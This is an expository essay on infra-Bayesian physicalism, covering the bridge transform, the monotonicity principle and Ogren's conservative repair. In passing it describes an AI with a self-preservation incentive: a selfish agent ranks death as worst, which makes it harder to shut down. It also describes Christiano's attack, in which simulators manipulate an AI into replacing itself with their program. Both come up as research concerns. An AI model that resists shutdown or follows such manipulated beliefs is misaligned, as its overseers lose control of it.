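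A reader of Gelb's essay doubted that irreflexivity always prevents learning. Suppose a learner is trying to find out which of two functions is assigning numbers to networks of points. One function gives the size of the largest group in which all points are connected to each other, and the other gives the size of the largest group in which no points are connected to each other. Both are NP-hard to compute, so an efficient learner can't run either hypothesis in general. But it can ask about a network of $n$ points that are all connected to each other. The answer is $n$ for the first function and 1 for the second, so the learner can identify the function with a single question.

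The reply in the discussion was that such cases are contrived. A designer who didn't already know a great deal about the real universe would need an extremely broad class of hypotheses to include an exact description of it, and any agent would be very unlikely to learn such a class efficiently. This seems right, but it doesn't show that incomplete hypotheses solve the problem. In a complicated world, an incomplete hypothesis might need almost as much detail as a complete one to guarantee the agent anything useful.

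### Updating on what did not happen

An agent that updates a credal set carelessly can regret its earlier plan. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent sees the coin and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments.

- In COPY, it earns 1 if it says what the coin shows and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin shows tails. When the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

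Saying "tails" after tails helps in COPY and costs nothing in REVERSE HEADS. The remaining question is what to say after heads.

| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the best plan is always to say "tails". If the coin then shows heads and the agent considers only what it can still earn, both answers look equally good, because each earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The agent then has no reason to keep to its plan. To stay consistent, it has to remember how much reward it would have received in each environment if the coin had shown tails. The tails case contributes 0.5 to its expected reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Adding these amounts reproduces the figures in the table.

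Besides probability distributions, infra-Bayesian beliefs may therefore include measures whose total is less than 1, along with a record of the reward expected from other branches. Kosoy acknowledged to Filan that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described an equivalent update rule in different terms. Physicalism uses a related object called a contribution, which is like a probability distribution except that its total may be less than 1.

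### Joint beliefs about programs and physics

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a computational universe assigns an output to every program under consideration, and Γ is the set of all computational universes. With two programs that each output 0 or 1, Γ has four elements (00, 01, 10 and 11), only one of which is correct. In realistic cases, an element of Γ would answer a vast number of questions. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives examples ranging from "What is 7 × 9?" to how a precise model of someone's brain would respond to a kiss in a thunderstorm.

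Some programs never halt and so have no output, but Kosoy and Appel let each computational universe assign them one. Kosoy explained to Filan that this does no harm, because the agent will never see evidence about the imaginary output and will remain uncertain about it.

The physical side of each hypothesis is its own set Φ of possible states, or complete histories, of the physical world. One hypothesis might describe the world as tennis balls and people, another as atoms, and a third as quantum fields.

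A physicalist hypothesis Θ is a joint belief about Γ and Φ. For example, someone running a program may not know its output or what number will appear on the screen, but still be confident that the two will match. Formally, Θ contains a set of probability distributions over pairs $(y,x)$, where $y$ is a computational universe and $x$ is a physical state, and all the contributions below them.

Kosoy and Appel also use a subset $\alpha$ of Γ to express which facts about programs the physical world reveals. This subset contains every computational universe consistent with the physical world. If 7 × 9 is 63 in every universe in $\alpha$, the physical world is running that computation. If the answer is 16 in one universe in $\alpha$ and 42 in another, nothing physical can depend on it. This means, for instance, that nobody has entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in a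 7-by-9 grid.

A set $\alpha$ can also express partial facts. For example, with two programs, $\alpha=\{00,11\}$ means the physical world reveals that their outputs are equal but not what they are.

### The bridge transform

The bridge transform takes a hypothesis about pairs $(y,x)$ and produces beliefs about triples $(y,\alpha,x)$, where $\alpha$ represents which computations are running. It is based on the idea that if physics doesn't determine a computation's output, we should be able to change that output without changing anything physical.

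More exactly, a contribution $\theta$ over triples belongs to the bridge transform $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ if it meets two conditions. It must give positive weight only to triples in which $y$ is in $\alpha$, since the true computational universe can't be one that the physical world excludes. And for every function $s$ from Γ to Γ,

$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\Big(\chi_{y\in\alpha}\,(s\times\mathrm{id})_*\,\theta\Big)\in\Theta$$

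The formula describes a test that starts from the right.

1. Replace each computational universe $y$ with $s(y)$, and leave $\alpha$ and the physical state $x$ alone.
2. Discard any triple in which the new universe is not in $\alpha$, because that change would contradict a fact that physics reveals.
3. Ignore $\alpha$ and look only at the remaining pairs of universes and physical states.
4. Check that the original hypothesis allows the result.

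Discarding triples is the reason for using contributions, since what remains may have a total weight below 1. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism proofs part I* restates the condition in terms of expected values. For every function $s$ and every function $g$ with values between 0 and 1,

$$E_\theta\big[1_{s(y)\in\alpha}\;g(s(y),x)\big]\ \le\ \max_{\eta\in\Theta}E_\eta\big[g(y,x)\big]$$

where $1_{s(y)\in\alpha}$ is 1 if the new universe is in $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise. This version is easier to apply to examples.

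### One program and a lamp

Suppose there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output. The physical world consists of a lamp, which is on with probability 0.1 if the output is 0 and 0.7 if the output is 1.

The program is not running when $\alpha=\{0,1\}$, because the physical world then leaves both outputs open. Let $u_{\text{on}}$ be the probability that the program is not running and the lamp is on, and $u_{\text{off}}$ the probability that it is not running and the lamp is off. Choose $s$ to replace every output with 0. All the cases in which the program is not running then become cases with output 0, and the hypothesis limits how likely those can be:

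$$u_{\text{on}}\le 0.1,\qquad u_{\text{off}}\le 0.9$$

Replacing every output with 1 gives

$$u_{\text{on}}\le 0.7,\qquad u_{\text{off}}\le 0.3$$

All four limits must hold, so the probability that the program is not running is at most $0.1+0.3=0.4$.

This limit depends on the distance between the two distributions for the lamp. The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences in probability over all outcomes:

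$$d=\tfrac12\big(|0.1-0.7|+|0.9-0.3|\big)=0.6$$

Kosoy and Appel proved that for a single program with two outputs and any such pair of distributions, the highest probability that the program is not running is $1-d$. The program may not be running if its output makes no difference to the lamp ($d=0$), and it is certainly running if the lamp always shows its output ($d=1$).

A simple mechanism reaches the limit of 0.4. Suppose 40% of the time the lamp comes on with probability 0.25, regardless of the program's output. The other 60% of the time, someone runs the program and the lamp shows its output. The lamp is on with probability $0.4\times0.25=0.1$ if the output is 0, and $0.1+0.6=0.7$ if the output is 1. But someone might run the program every time and switch the lamp through a noisy circuit that produces the same probabilities. The hypothesis is the same for both mechanisms, so 0.4 is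 only an upper limit.

The bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a more detailed description of the world might always reveal some small feature that depends on the program. This asymmetry restricts the preferences a physicalist agent can have.

A more detailed description doesn't always reveal more computation. For example, adding the lamp's shadow to the description doesn't change the beliefs about which programs are running if the shadow depends on the program only through the lamp.

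### Why one probability distribution is not enough

The lamp example depends on Knightian uncertainty about the program's output. Suppose instead that the agent gives each output a probability of exactly 50% and the lamp ignores the program. We would expect the program to count as possibly not running, but the bridge transform does not allow this.

To see why, let $u$ be the probability that the program is not running, $a$ the probability that it is running with output 0, and $b$ the probability that it is running with output 1. If we replace every output with 0, the weight on output 0 becomes $a+u$, which can't exceed 0.5. Replacing every output with 1 shows that $b+u$ can't exceed 0.5 either. Therefore

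$$a+b+2u\le 1$$

But the three probabilities add up to 1, so $u$ must be 0. The 50% is in effect a fixed fact about the output, so we can no longer change the output freely. If we only allow beliefs that add up to 1, every program counts as running.

Something similar happens when the agent is certain of a mathematical fact. If 2 + 2 equals 4 in every computational universe that a hypothesis allows, the hypothesis also implies that the physical world reveals this fact. Whether a computation is running may then seem to depend on what somebody knows. Kosoy and Appel tentatively answer that the agent is part of the physical world, so once it has learned a fact, its memory is a physical record of that fact. They suggest trying to prove that different physicalist agents would agree about which facts the world reveals, but they have not proved this.

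Kosoy and Appel apply the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately, drop the physical states, and only then combine the results using the prior. If we averaged the hypotheses first, a running program might appear not to be running. For example, the lamp might show the program's output under one hypothesis and the opposite under another. The program is running under both, but in their average the lamp could be on half the time whatever the output was.

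### How the agent finds itself

A physicalist agent knows its own source code, $G$, a program that takes a history of actions and observations and outputs the next action. To find itself in a hypothesis, the agent checks which histories the physical world is running $G$ on.

Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent that has to work out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. In place of a bridge rule, the agent compares what the world would be like if $G$ responded to a red room by lifting its left hand with what it would be like if $G$ lifted its right. If the physical world differs between the two cases, the world is running $G$ with a red room as input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one.

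In this theory, the number of identical copies makes no difference. The world either runs $G$ on a given history or doesn't, possibly with some probability in between. If two servers that run $G$ on the same history counted as two copies, Kosoy asks, how should we count a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or one with thicker wires? There is no obvious point at which one copy becomes two. Copies with different histories, such as one in a red room and one in a green room, do count separately.

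The agent's loss function (the opposite of a reward) also depends on which computations are running and what they output, and this determines what the agent can care about. A selfish agent's loss depends on the inputs on which the world runs the agent's code. An agent that wants diamonds, as in Soares's example, needs a theory of physics in which someone has defined diamonds. It then cares whether the world runs a computation that simulates this physics with plenty of diamonds.

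A loss function that referred directly to physical states would need a translation from every possible Φ, which would bring back the problems of bridge rules. Avoiding these problems leaves the agent unable to distinguish a diamond from a sufficiently detailed simulation of one. Kosoy accepts this consequence, but someone who thinks that only real diamonds matter would have reason to reject the theory.

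### Comparing policies

To evaluate a policy, the agent considers what would happen if its code followed that policy. A simple way to do this in infra-Bayesianism is to keep only the contributions that give no weight to any other output. In the lamp example, the remaining contributions give the lamp a 10% chance of being on if the supposed output is 0, and a 70% chance if it is 1.

This procedure never divides by the probability of an action, so it avoids one difficulty in the five-and-ten problem. But the agent must have Knightian uncertainty about its own choice. If it gave itself a 30% chance of taking some action, the remaining contributions would have a total weight of at most 0.3, so it would count at most 30% of that action's loss. An action it was certain not to take would seem to have no loss.

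The procedure also does not protect the agent from a bad hypothesis. For example, a hypothesis that taking the \$10 pays nothing may mislead the agent until it tries the \$10 or learns the truth another way.

The most obvious definition would require $G$ to follow the policy $\pi$ on every possible history. Kosoy and Appel found this too demanding. Someone might simulate the agent with false memories, and an agent that took responsibility for what it did in that situation could never fully trust its own memory. It would then have no guarantee of learning anything. Their definition therefore requires $G$ to follow $\pi$ only on a history $h$ that meets two conditions:

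- the physical world has run $G$ at every earlier step of $h$, and $G$ did output the actions that $h$ records
- any results from the agent's computer that $h$ records are correct.

Sleep or general anesthesia doesn't break such a history, because only the sequence of actions and observations matters.

Let $C_\pi$ be the set of all pairs $(y,\alpha)$ that are consistent with $\pi$ in this sense, and let $B$ be the combined belief about such pairs, after the bridge transform and the weighting by the prior. The agent chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case loss:

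$$\min_\pi\ \max_{\theta\in B,\ \text{supp}\,\theta\subseteq C_\pi}E_\theta\big[L(y,\alpha)\big]$$

where the condition on $\theta$ means that it gives positive weight only to pairs in $C_\pi$. Kosoy and Appel call their definition of $C_\pi$ tentative. Their main result in its favor is that $C_\pi$ depends only on what $\pi$ does in histories that could arise from following $\pi$.

### Turing laws

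A theory that doesn't assume a boundary between agent and world should still give the usual answers when there is one. To test this, Kosoy and Appel translated Cartesian hypotheses into physicalist ones. They treated the agent's complete history of actions and observations as the physical state, and left the agent's policy completely uncertain.

They proved that for a selfish agent, both theories then give every policy the same worst-case loss. If $W(\pi)$ is the credal set of complete histories that the Cartesian hypothesis allows under $\pi$, the physicalist loss equals

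$$\max_{\mu\in W(\pi)}E_\mu[\text{loss of the history}]$$

They used Turing laws to extend this result to agents with a computer. A Turing law is a Cartesian hypothesis that also covers the outputs of programs other than the agent's own. It may link these outputs to the environment, but the beliefs about the outputs can't depend on the agent's policy. If the results the agent expects from its computer always agree with the programs' outputs, the physicalist and Cartesian losses are again equal.

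An agent like the one in Turing reinforcement learning can be a special case of a physicalist agent. The bridge transform may leave it unclear which programs other than the agent's own are running. This doesn't matter for a selfish agent, because its loss depends only on the inputs to its own code.

The equivalence fails if the agent simulates itself on its computer. A selfish physicalist agent expects to have the simulated experiences too, while a Cartesian agent treats the simulation as an ordinary program. The two agents also differ if a predictor simulates the agent in a situation that never arises in reality, because the physicalist agent may count the loss in that simulation as its own. Kosoy and Appel expected that agents with less selfish goals could avoid this, but left the question for later work.

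### The complaints against Cartesian agents

Kosoy and Appel wanted to replace Cartesian agents for several reasons, including the length of bridge rules. They suspect that a bridge rule takes more bits to specify than the laws of physics, which would undermine the original reason for preferring simple hypotheses.

Even 1,000 additional bits add at most about 1,000 bits to the total predictive loss of Solomonoff's method, which is little over a long life. Kosoy and Appel argue, however, that learning can be much slower when an agent acts, for example when it has to guess a password. The password comparison is only partly convincing, because sensors usually provide far more feedback than a lock does.

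Physicalist hypotheses need no bridge rules, but they must specify how the outputs of programs, including the agent's own code, relate to physical states. Filan asked how much work this takes. Kosoy answered that the prior would initially allow any relationship and the agent would narrow it down from experience. Until someone specifies the prior, it is hard to tell how much description is saved by doing without bridge rules.

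Another complaint is that a Cartesian agent gives far too much weight to the idea that throwing a towel over its camera can change the laws of physics. "All pixels are black" is a simple event in terms of the agent's observations. The agent can therefore modify an ordinary hypothesis so that the fine-structure constant (which sets the strength of electromagnetism) changes whenever this happens, and the hypothesis becomes only slightly more complex. If the exception takes 20 bits, the modified hypothesis has about a millionth of the original's weight. A single blackout without such a change would refute this exception, but there are many other simple events that the agent has not yet seen.

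The physicalist answer is stronger here. A camera with black pixels is very complicated to describe in terms of particles, so a law that mentioned it would be very long. A hypothesis might instead refer to the input of the agent's own program, but it would then have to include that program's source code. For a program of 10,000 bits, this would reduce the hypothesis's weight by a factor of about $2^{10{,}000}$ rather than $2^{20}$. The protection therefore depends on the length of the agent's code, and no one has yet proved how large the protection is.

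Cartesian agents also have trouble reasoning about their own origins. The theory of evolution explains why we exist, and people count that in its favor. A Cartesian agent can consider an environment in which evolution took place and look for fossils, but it can't treat its own existence as evidence because all of its hypotheses take that existence for granted.

A physicalist hypothesis may imply that the agent's code runs in many situations, or in none. Suppose the agent gives two hypotheses equal prior weight, and its code has a 90% chance of running under one and a 1% chance under the other. Its choices then have 90 times as much influence on its expected loss through the first, so it will mostly act as if the first is true. Hypotheses under which the agent has every possible experience also tend to have little influence on its choices, since everything happens whatever the agent does.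 Kosoy and Appel note exceptions, such as a loss function that depends only on actions, but consider them contrived.

One complaint is based on an argument by Paul Christiano. Intelligent beings in a universe with simple laws might want to influence ours. They could simulate the observations of an AI that we are building and write them somewhere easy to describe, such as the spins of certain electrons. The AI would then have to consider whether it is in our universe, with a long bridge rule for its camera, or in the simulation, with a short one. If the simulation explanation is 100 bits shorter overall, a simplicity prior favors it by a factor of about $10^{30}$.

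The simulators can now make the AI expect whatever they like. For example, they could make it expect a disaster unless it immediately replaces itself with a program of their choice. The prediction is false in our universe, but the AI will discover this only after it has replaced itself. An AI that only makes forecasts isn't safe either, since a single false forecast could lead people to do something irreversible.

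Physicalism removes the advantage the simulators gain from a shorter bridge rule, but it doesn't rule out the attack. The simulators' universe might still have simpler laws than ours, and a saving of 10 bits would favor it by about 1,000 to 1. Kosoy and Appel claim only that such hypotheses would no longer be overwhelmingly likely, and hope that further safeguards could deal with them. Kosoy also conjectured, though nobody had proved it, that physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree with each other, because none of them treats its own viewpoint as special. An AI would then conclude that it was in a simulation only if its users had reason to conclude the same.

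Some Cartesian agents might also discover physicalism for themselves. AIXI can't, because a physicalist hypothesis has to include the agent's source code, and AIXI is uncomputable, so it has no finite code. But Kosoy pointed out to Filan that a Turing reinforcement learner might be able to run short versions of its own code on its computer and use them to define a physicalist hypothesis. This would reduce some of the problems, though Kosoy still expected an agent that starts as a physicalist to have advantages.

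### Missing pieces

Kosoy and Appel did not prove any regret bounds for physicalist agents, so their claim that such agents should learn faster is still a conjecture. Kosoy expected some simple bounds to follow from the theory. For example, if a harmless experiment can reveal which universe the agent is in, the agent should do as well as if it had known from the start. The same should hold for the result of a computation that the agent can run without penalty. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb's later introduction to the subject, covers regret bounds for decision processes in which credal sets replace the usual transition probabilities, but those processes are Cartesian. Kosoy's later work on metacognitive agents deals with learning in physicalism.

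The theory also lacks a standard prior. Kosoy suggested adapting Solomonoff's method by giving its programs access to an oracle whose answers are subject to Knightian uncertainty, but the 2021 work does not define such a prior. Without one, we can't work out how much weight the theory gives to a hostile simulation or to a strange law about cameras.

There is no obvious physicalist version of AIXI to use as a benchmark, because an agent without finite source code can't look for itself in the world. Kosoy and Appel instead measure a program's intelligence by how rarely a policy drawn at random from some baseline would do at least as well:

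$$g=-\log_2\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[\text{loss}(\pi)\le\text{loss}(G)\big]$$

where $\xi$ is the baseline distribution over policies. If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as $G$, its intelligence is 10 bits. They expect that some programs would exceed any given level, since a program could obtain its own code and then search for a nearly optimal policy by brute force. They had not proved this, and the search would be far too slow to use.

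Quantum physics is another gap, because the theory describes the world by ordinary states rather than a quantum state. In the interview, Kosoy outlined a possible solution in which every measurable quantity has a definite value, with the probabilities of ordinary quantum mechanics. There would be complete Knightian uncertainty about how the values of different quantities are related. Kosoy believed this reproduces the usual predictions, but described the work as very preliminary and had written out only some simple cases in detail.

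The theorems in the 2021 work apply to finite sets of programs and states and a fixed time limit. Even with these restrictions, computing the bridge transform directly from its definition would be impractical. Three programs that each output 0 or 1 give eight computational universes, 256 possible sets $\alpha$, and $8^8$, or about 17 million, functions $s$ to check. Ten programs give about $10^{308}$ possible sets $\alpha$. Special cases like the lamp are much easier, and others may have good shortcuts, but Kosoy and Appel did not analyze how much computation the transform requires. An agent that used it would have to decide which of these calculations were worth the time.

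## Why more computation could never be worse, and the repairs, 2021 to 2026

An agent that follows the 2021 version of infra-Bayesian physicalism can want a program to run, but wanting a program not to run has no effect on the agent's actions. Kosoy and Appel named this restriction the monotonicity principle. If the programs' outputs are held fixed, running more programs can never increase the agent's loss. Kosoy told Filan that this was the strangest and most controversial part of the theory.

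### A preference with no effect

The principle follows from the bridge transform and worst-case choice. The set α contains the computational universes consistent with the physical world, so a smaller α means the world reveals more about programs. A belief that passes the bridge transform's test still passes if we replace some of its sets α with smaller ones that still contain the true universe. The test discards every case in which the altered universe falls outside α, so with smaller sets it discards at least as much as before. The new belief then passes because the original hypothesis allows anything below what it already allows. So whenever the agent thinks a program may not be running, it must also allow for the possibility that the program is running.

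Kosoy and Appel proved that for beliefs with this property, the worst-case expected loss stays the same if we replace the loss function $L$ with

$$L_{\max}(y,\alpha)=\max_{\alpha'\subseteq\alpha,\ y\in\alpha'}L(y,\alpha')$$

This function never increases as α decreases, so an agent whose loss function violates the principle evaluates its beliefs in the same way as an agent whose loss function obeys the principle.

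In the example of one program and a lamp, the highest probability that the program is not running is $1-d$, where $d$ measures how much the program's output affects the lamp. The highest probability that the program is running is always 1. Suppose an agent loses 1 if it doesn't get what it wants.

| Effect of the output on the lamp | Worst-case loss if the agent wants the program to run | Worst-case loss if it wants the program not to run |
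|---|---|---|
| None ($d=0$) | 1 | 1 |
| Partial ($d=0.6$) | 0.4 | 1 |
| Complete ($d=1$) | 0 | 1 |

An agent that wants the program to run has a reason to connect it to the lamp. An agent that wants it not to run expects a loss of 1 in every case, so it has no reason to prevent the program from running, even if the program simulates a person in pain.

### Red rooms and green rooms

Kosoy illustrated the principle with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Let $R$ be the program that computes what the agent does after seeing a red room, and $G$ the same for a green room. If we ignore partial facts, such as $R$ and $G$ having equal outputs, the world may run neither program, only $R$, only $G$, or both. Writing these cases as $\alpha_\emptyset$, $\alpha_R$, $\alpha_G$ and $\alpha_{RG}$, the principle requires

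$$L(\alpha_\emptyset)\ge L(\alpha_R),\qquad L(\alpha_\emptyset)\ge L(\alpha_G)$$

$$L(\alpha_R)\ge L(\alpha_{RG}),\qquad L(\alpha_G)\ge L(\alpha_{RG})$$

Having neither experience must be worst (or tied for worst), and having both must be best. The agent may still like red rooms far more than green ones. But if we try to give it a strong dislike of green rooms, using the losses in the middle column below, the formula for $L_{\max}$ turns them into the losses in the right column.

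| Experiences | Intended loss | Effective loss |
|---|---|---|
| Red room only | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 5 | 10 |
| Green room only | 10 | 10 |

We wanted the agent to prefer nonexistence to a life in the green room, but it is now indifferent between them. It also no longer minds if someone adds a copy of it in a green room when there is already one in a red room.

Kosoy and Appel's own loss function for selfish agents has the same character. If $h$ ranges over the histories on which the world runs the agent, and $L(d)$ is the loss of a complete life $d$, then

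$$L_{\text{phys}}=\min_{h}\ \max_{d\text{ extending }h}L(d)$$

The copy with the lowest loss determines the agent's overall loss. If a copy dies early, the agent assigns it the highest loss it could have ended with had it lived on. For example, if two copies live complete lives with losses of 2 and 9, the overall loss is 2. If the first copy instead dies when its final loss could still have been anything from 1 to 10, its loss counts as 10, and the overall loss becomes 9.

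For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome, and another copy of itself is never bad. Kosoy and Appel point out that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about. Creating another world that never interacts with ours can't make things worse, however miserable its inhabitants are.

### Four responses from Kosoy and Appel

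Most people can imagine outcomes worse than death, and worlds it would be better not to create. Kosoy and Appel found it most plausible that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but humans are not perfect physicalists. There was no evolutionary need for humans to be physicalists, and it took centuries for people to stop regarding human minds as metaphysically special. If so, we might need a theory of Cartesian agents living in a physicalist universe.

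They thought it somewhat less likely that the formalism itself is wrong. They already knew an easy way to avoid the principle, by keeping only the beliefs in which as few programs as possible are running. But this breaks the relationship between coarse and detailed descriptions of the world, and they expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn.

A third possibility is that nobody can be certain what death is like, because no agent has died before. An agent that gives some weight to an afterlife will rank death above the worst possible outcome. This seems an implausible account of human preferences, since people who are sure there is no afterlife can prefer death to prolonged torture. The remaining option was to endorse the principle and its odd consequences.

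Kosoy and Appel also argued that the principle might do little harm in practice. An AI that learned its user's loss function and then applied the monotonic version would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and an even worse future. But something must already have gone terribly wrong if those are the only options. The AI might also create several separate worlds, only some of them good. Kosoy and Appel saw little incentive for this, except when an AI has to satisfy several users. It might then build one world for Alice and one for Bob, ignoring the atrocities against Bob in Alice's world. They acknowledged that they could easily have overlooked other failures.

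About a year later, Kosoy still regarded the conflict with human preferences as the strongest objection to the theory, and proposed "transcartesian" agents, which treat their user, rather than themselves, as special. Each hypothesis would include a rule for reading the user's actions and observations off the physical state, and the loss could depend on those actions and observations without obeying the principle. This brings back the drawbacks of bridge rules. The AI might also believe that it is in a simulation, but Kosoy argues that the user would then find the same hypothesis compelling.

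### Torture and ice cream

David Matolcsi argues in *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* that the problem is not specific to physicalism. His argument adds one moral assumption, that the badness of torturing $n$ identical copies of a person grows more slowly than $n$. Kosoy accepts an extreme version of this assumption, in which the number of copies makes no difference.

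Suppose an agent can create a new person and torture them for a hundred years, and in return a child gets an ice cream. The agent has no information about the inside of quarks, so in the worst case they contain an enormous number of copies of exactly this torture. If badness grows with the square root of the number of copies, and there are already $N$ of them, one more adds

$$\sqrt{N+1}-\sqrt N\approx\frac{1}{2\sqrt N}$$

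With $N=10^{20}$, this is about $5\times10^{-11}$ times the badness of a single case. The ice cream keeps its full value because the worst case contains no hidden ice creams, so the agent accepts the offer.

A Bayesian that also believed in a huge universe with many copies of everything would still refuse. It would have no reason to expect more copies of the torture than of the ice cream, so both would lose value together. The problem comes from the asymmetry of worst-case reasoning. Matolcsi notes that counting every copy in full would avoid the problem, but infra-Bayesian physicalism would then need substantial changes.

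Kosoy replied that the conclusion follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything to be simulated anywhere. This seems right. If a hypothesis limits the hidden copies to three, for instance, one more adds $\sqrt4-\sqrt3$, or about 27% of the badness of a single case, which should more than outweigh an ice cream. Physicalism uses the stronger assumption because that assumption gives hypotheses convenient mathematical properties when the agent moves to a more detailed description. Kosoy conjectures that these properties matter for learning, but doesn't know whether they are necessary.

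In the same discussion, a reader worried that an agent that assumes the worst would do horrible things, since they would still be better than what it assumes. Matolcsi answered that such an agent soon learns from what it can see. If the chair in the room stays intact, some law presumably protects it, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it. The problem remains for places the agent can't observe.

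Another reader thought pessimism was reasonable in most situations, because random changes to a body or a city nearly always make it worse. A minefield is an exception, since random meteorite strikes would clear some of the mines. The reader suggested assuming that whatever the agent doesn't control drifts toward the value of a completely randomized world, rather than that of the worst possible one. Nobody in the discussion worked out which of the theory's theorems would still hold with this change.

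### Allowing a hypothesis to rule out a program

Kosoy later found a way to drop the monotonicity principle. In 2025, Marcus Ogren set out the definitions and proofs in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*.

In the new version, a hypothesis Θ is a belief directly about pairs $(y,\alpha)$, without a separate physical state. Kosoy had earlier considered this possibility when a reader asked what the physical states added. The 2021 theory can also be written in this form, with α itself in the role of the physical state. Its hypotheses are then the ones that the bridge transform returns unchanged:

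$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times2^\Gamma}\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)=\Theta$$

Such a hypothesis has to include everything that the bridge transform produces, including every case with a smaller α and more programs running. The new condition only requires that whatever Θ already includes should pass the test:

$$(\mathrm{id}\times\mathrm{diag})_*\Theta\subseteq\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$$

where diag makes a second copy of α to serve as the physical state. Ogren proved that this is equivalent to two simpler requirements. Every belief in Θ must give weight only to pairs with $y\in\alpha$, and for every function $s$ from Γ to Γ and every θ in Θ,

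$$\chi_{y\in\alpha}\,(s\times\mathrm{id})_*\,\theta\in\Theta$$

Suppose there are three computational universes, and Θ allows certainty that universe 1 is correct while the physical world is consistent with all three. Θ must then also allow certainty in universe 2 or in universe 3, with the same α. An agent can't be sure that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something in the world computes it. But Θ no longer has to include a smaller α, so the agent can be sure that a program isn't running.

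Kosoy's rough interpretation is that if the output of a program $P$ determines whether another program $Q$ runs, then $P$ must run too. For example, let $Q$ run only when $P$ outputs 1. If $P$ were not running, we could change its output to 0 without changing anything physical. But $Q$ would then have to stop, which is a physical change. Similarly, if two programs are logically equivalent, either both run or neither does.

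Ogren's conservative bridge transform derives such hypotheses from ordinary beliefs about physics. It has four steps and starts from a joint belief Ξ about programs and physical states.

1. Apply the original bridge transform, which Ogren calls "liberal".
2. Keep only the maximal beliefs, meaning those in which no α could be larger. These have as few programs running as Ξ permits.
3. For each of these beliefs and each function $s$, replace $y$ with $s(y)$, discard the cases in which $s(y)$ is not in α, and include the result.
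4. Add all mixtures and limits of these beliefs, and everything below them.

In effect, a program doesn't run unless Ξ implies that it must. If the lamp ignores the program, for instance, we can enlarge every α to $\{0,1\}$ and still pass the test, so the conservative transform implies that the program is certainly not running. If the lamp always shows the output, the program is certainly running. An agent that dislikes the program now has a worst-case loss of 0 when the lamp ignores the program and 1 when the lamp shows its output, so it has a reason to keep the program away from the lamp.

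Ogren proved that the conservative transform always produces a valid hypothesis. The transform leaves valid hypotheses unchanged, so it can produce every valid hypothesis. The new condition is also easier to work with because if two hypotheses meet it, so does the hypothesis that allows only what they both allow. This was not true of the old condition.

The repair lets an agent prefer an empty world to one full of suffering. It also gives the agent a reason to analyze some programs without running them. An agent might want to know how a person would respond to torture but object to simulating the response in full. It doesn't need to compute every detail of the response to conclude that the person would suffer, and Ogren suggests that a physicalist agent would use such shortcuts.

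### What the repair leaves unsolved

The conservative transform includes the step that Kosoy and Appel had rejected in 2021, and their objection still applies. Suppose the agent describes a world by one lamp that ignores the program, and then discovers a second, tiny lamp that always shows the program's output. Under the conservative transform, the agent goes from being certain that the program isn't running to being certain that it is, whereas under the liberal transform it first allows both possibilities and then rules out the first.

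Kosoy accepts that the old principle still reflects a real limit on learning. An agent can learn from experience that a program is running, but any confidence that a program is not running has to come from its prior. This restricts the guarantees one can hope to prove. Matolcsi's example therefore has a different outcome only if the agent's hypotheses rule out hidden torture inside quarks; otherwise, the worst case is the same as before. The number of copies also still makes no difference in the theory, so repeating a simulation that is already running elsewhere adds nothing to the loss.

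### Is it a fact which programs are running?

The example with two lamps also makes it harder to say that there is an objective fact about which computations the physical world runs. Two agents could describe the same world at different levels of detail, and one could be certain that a program is running while the other is certain that it isn't. Choosing the more detailed description may not settle which agent is right, because there may always be an even more detailed one.

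Kosoy and Appel argued in 2021 that an agent's memory is a physical record of any mathematical fact it has learned. They added that a second agent who knows the first is a rational physicalist must then agree that the world reveals the fact. Their argument supports agreement about what agents have learned, but it doesn't settle disputes about programs no agent has examined. Agreement matters in practice because a loss function can depend on which programs are running, and an AI and its user can share such a loss function only if they agree on which programs those are.

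In another exchange with Kosoy, a skeptic raised a more basic doubt about whether the theory describes anything real. The skeptic regarded it as a plausible guess that gives consistent answers, but saw no reason to believe that the universe contains an assignment of outputs to programs in addition to its physical state. The skeptic wanted an explanation that started from ordinary confusions, such as whether a person who drinks alcohol starts running a different algorithm, and showed where they come from. Kosoy prefers to judge a philosophical claim by whether people can build an elegant mathematical theory around it that meets reasonable requirements and fits other well-supported theories. By that standard, the monotonicity principle counted against the 2021 version, and the lack of learning guarantees still counts against the new one.

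Kosoy has since renamed the theory "formal computational realism", partly to match the vocabulary of academic philosophy. The old name had become misleading, because one can read the theory as a rejection of physicalism. In the theory, a description of physics has no meaning until someone adds beliefs about computations. Filan asked about a quantum universe containing a computer that simulates classical physics, and a classical universe containing a computer that simulates quantum physics. Kosoy agreed that the agent's loss function can't really distinguish between the two universes.

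## Metacognitive agents, 2023 to 2026

Kosoy and Appel did not prove that physicalist agents can learn. To study how they might, Kosoy returned to Turing reinforcement learning, the 2019 proposal for a learner with a computer attached. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy renamed these learners metacognitive agents, because the theory of reinforcement learning assumes a world without traps.

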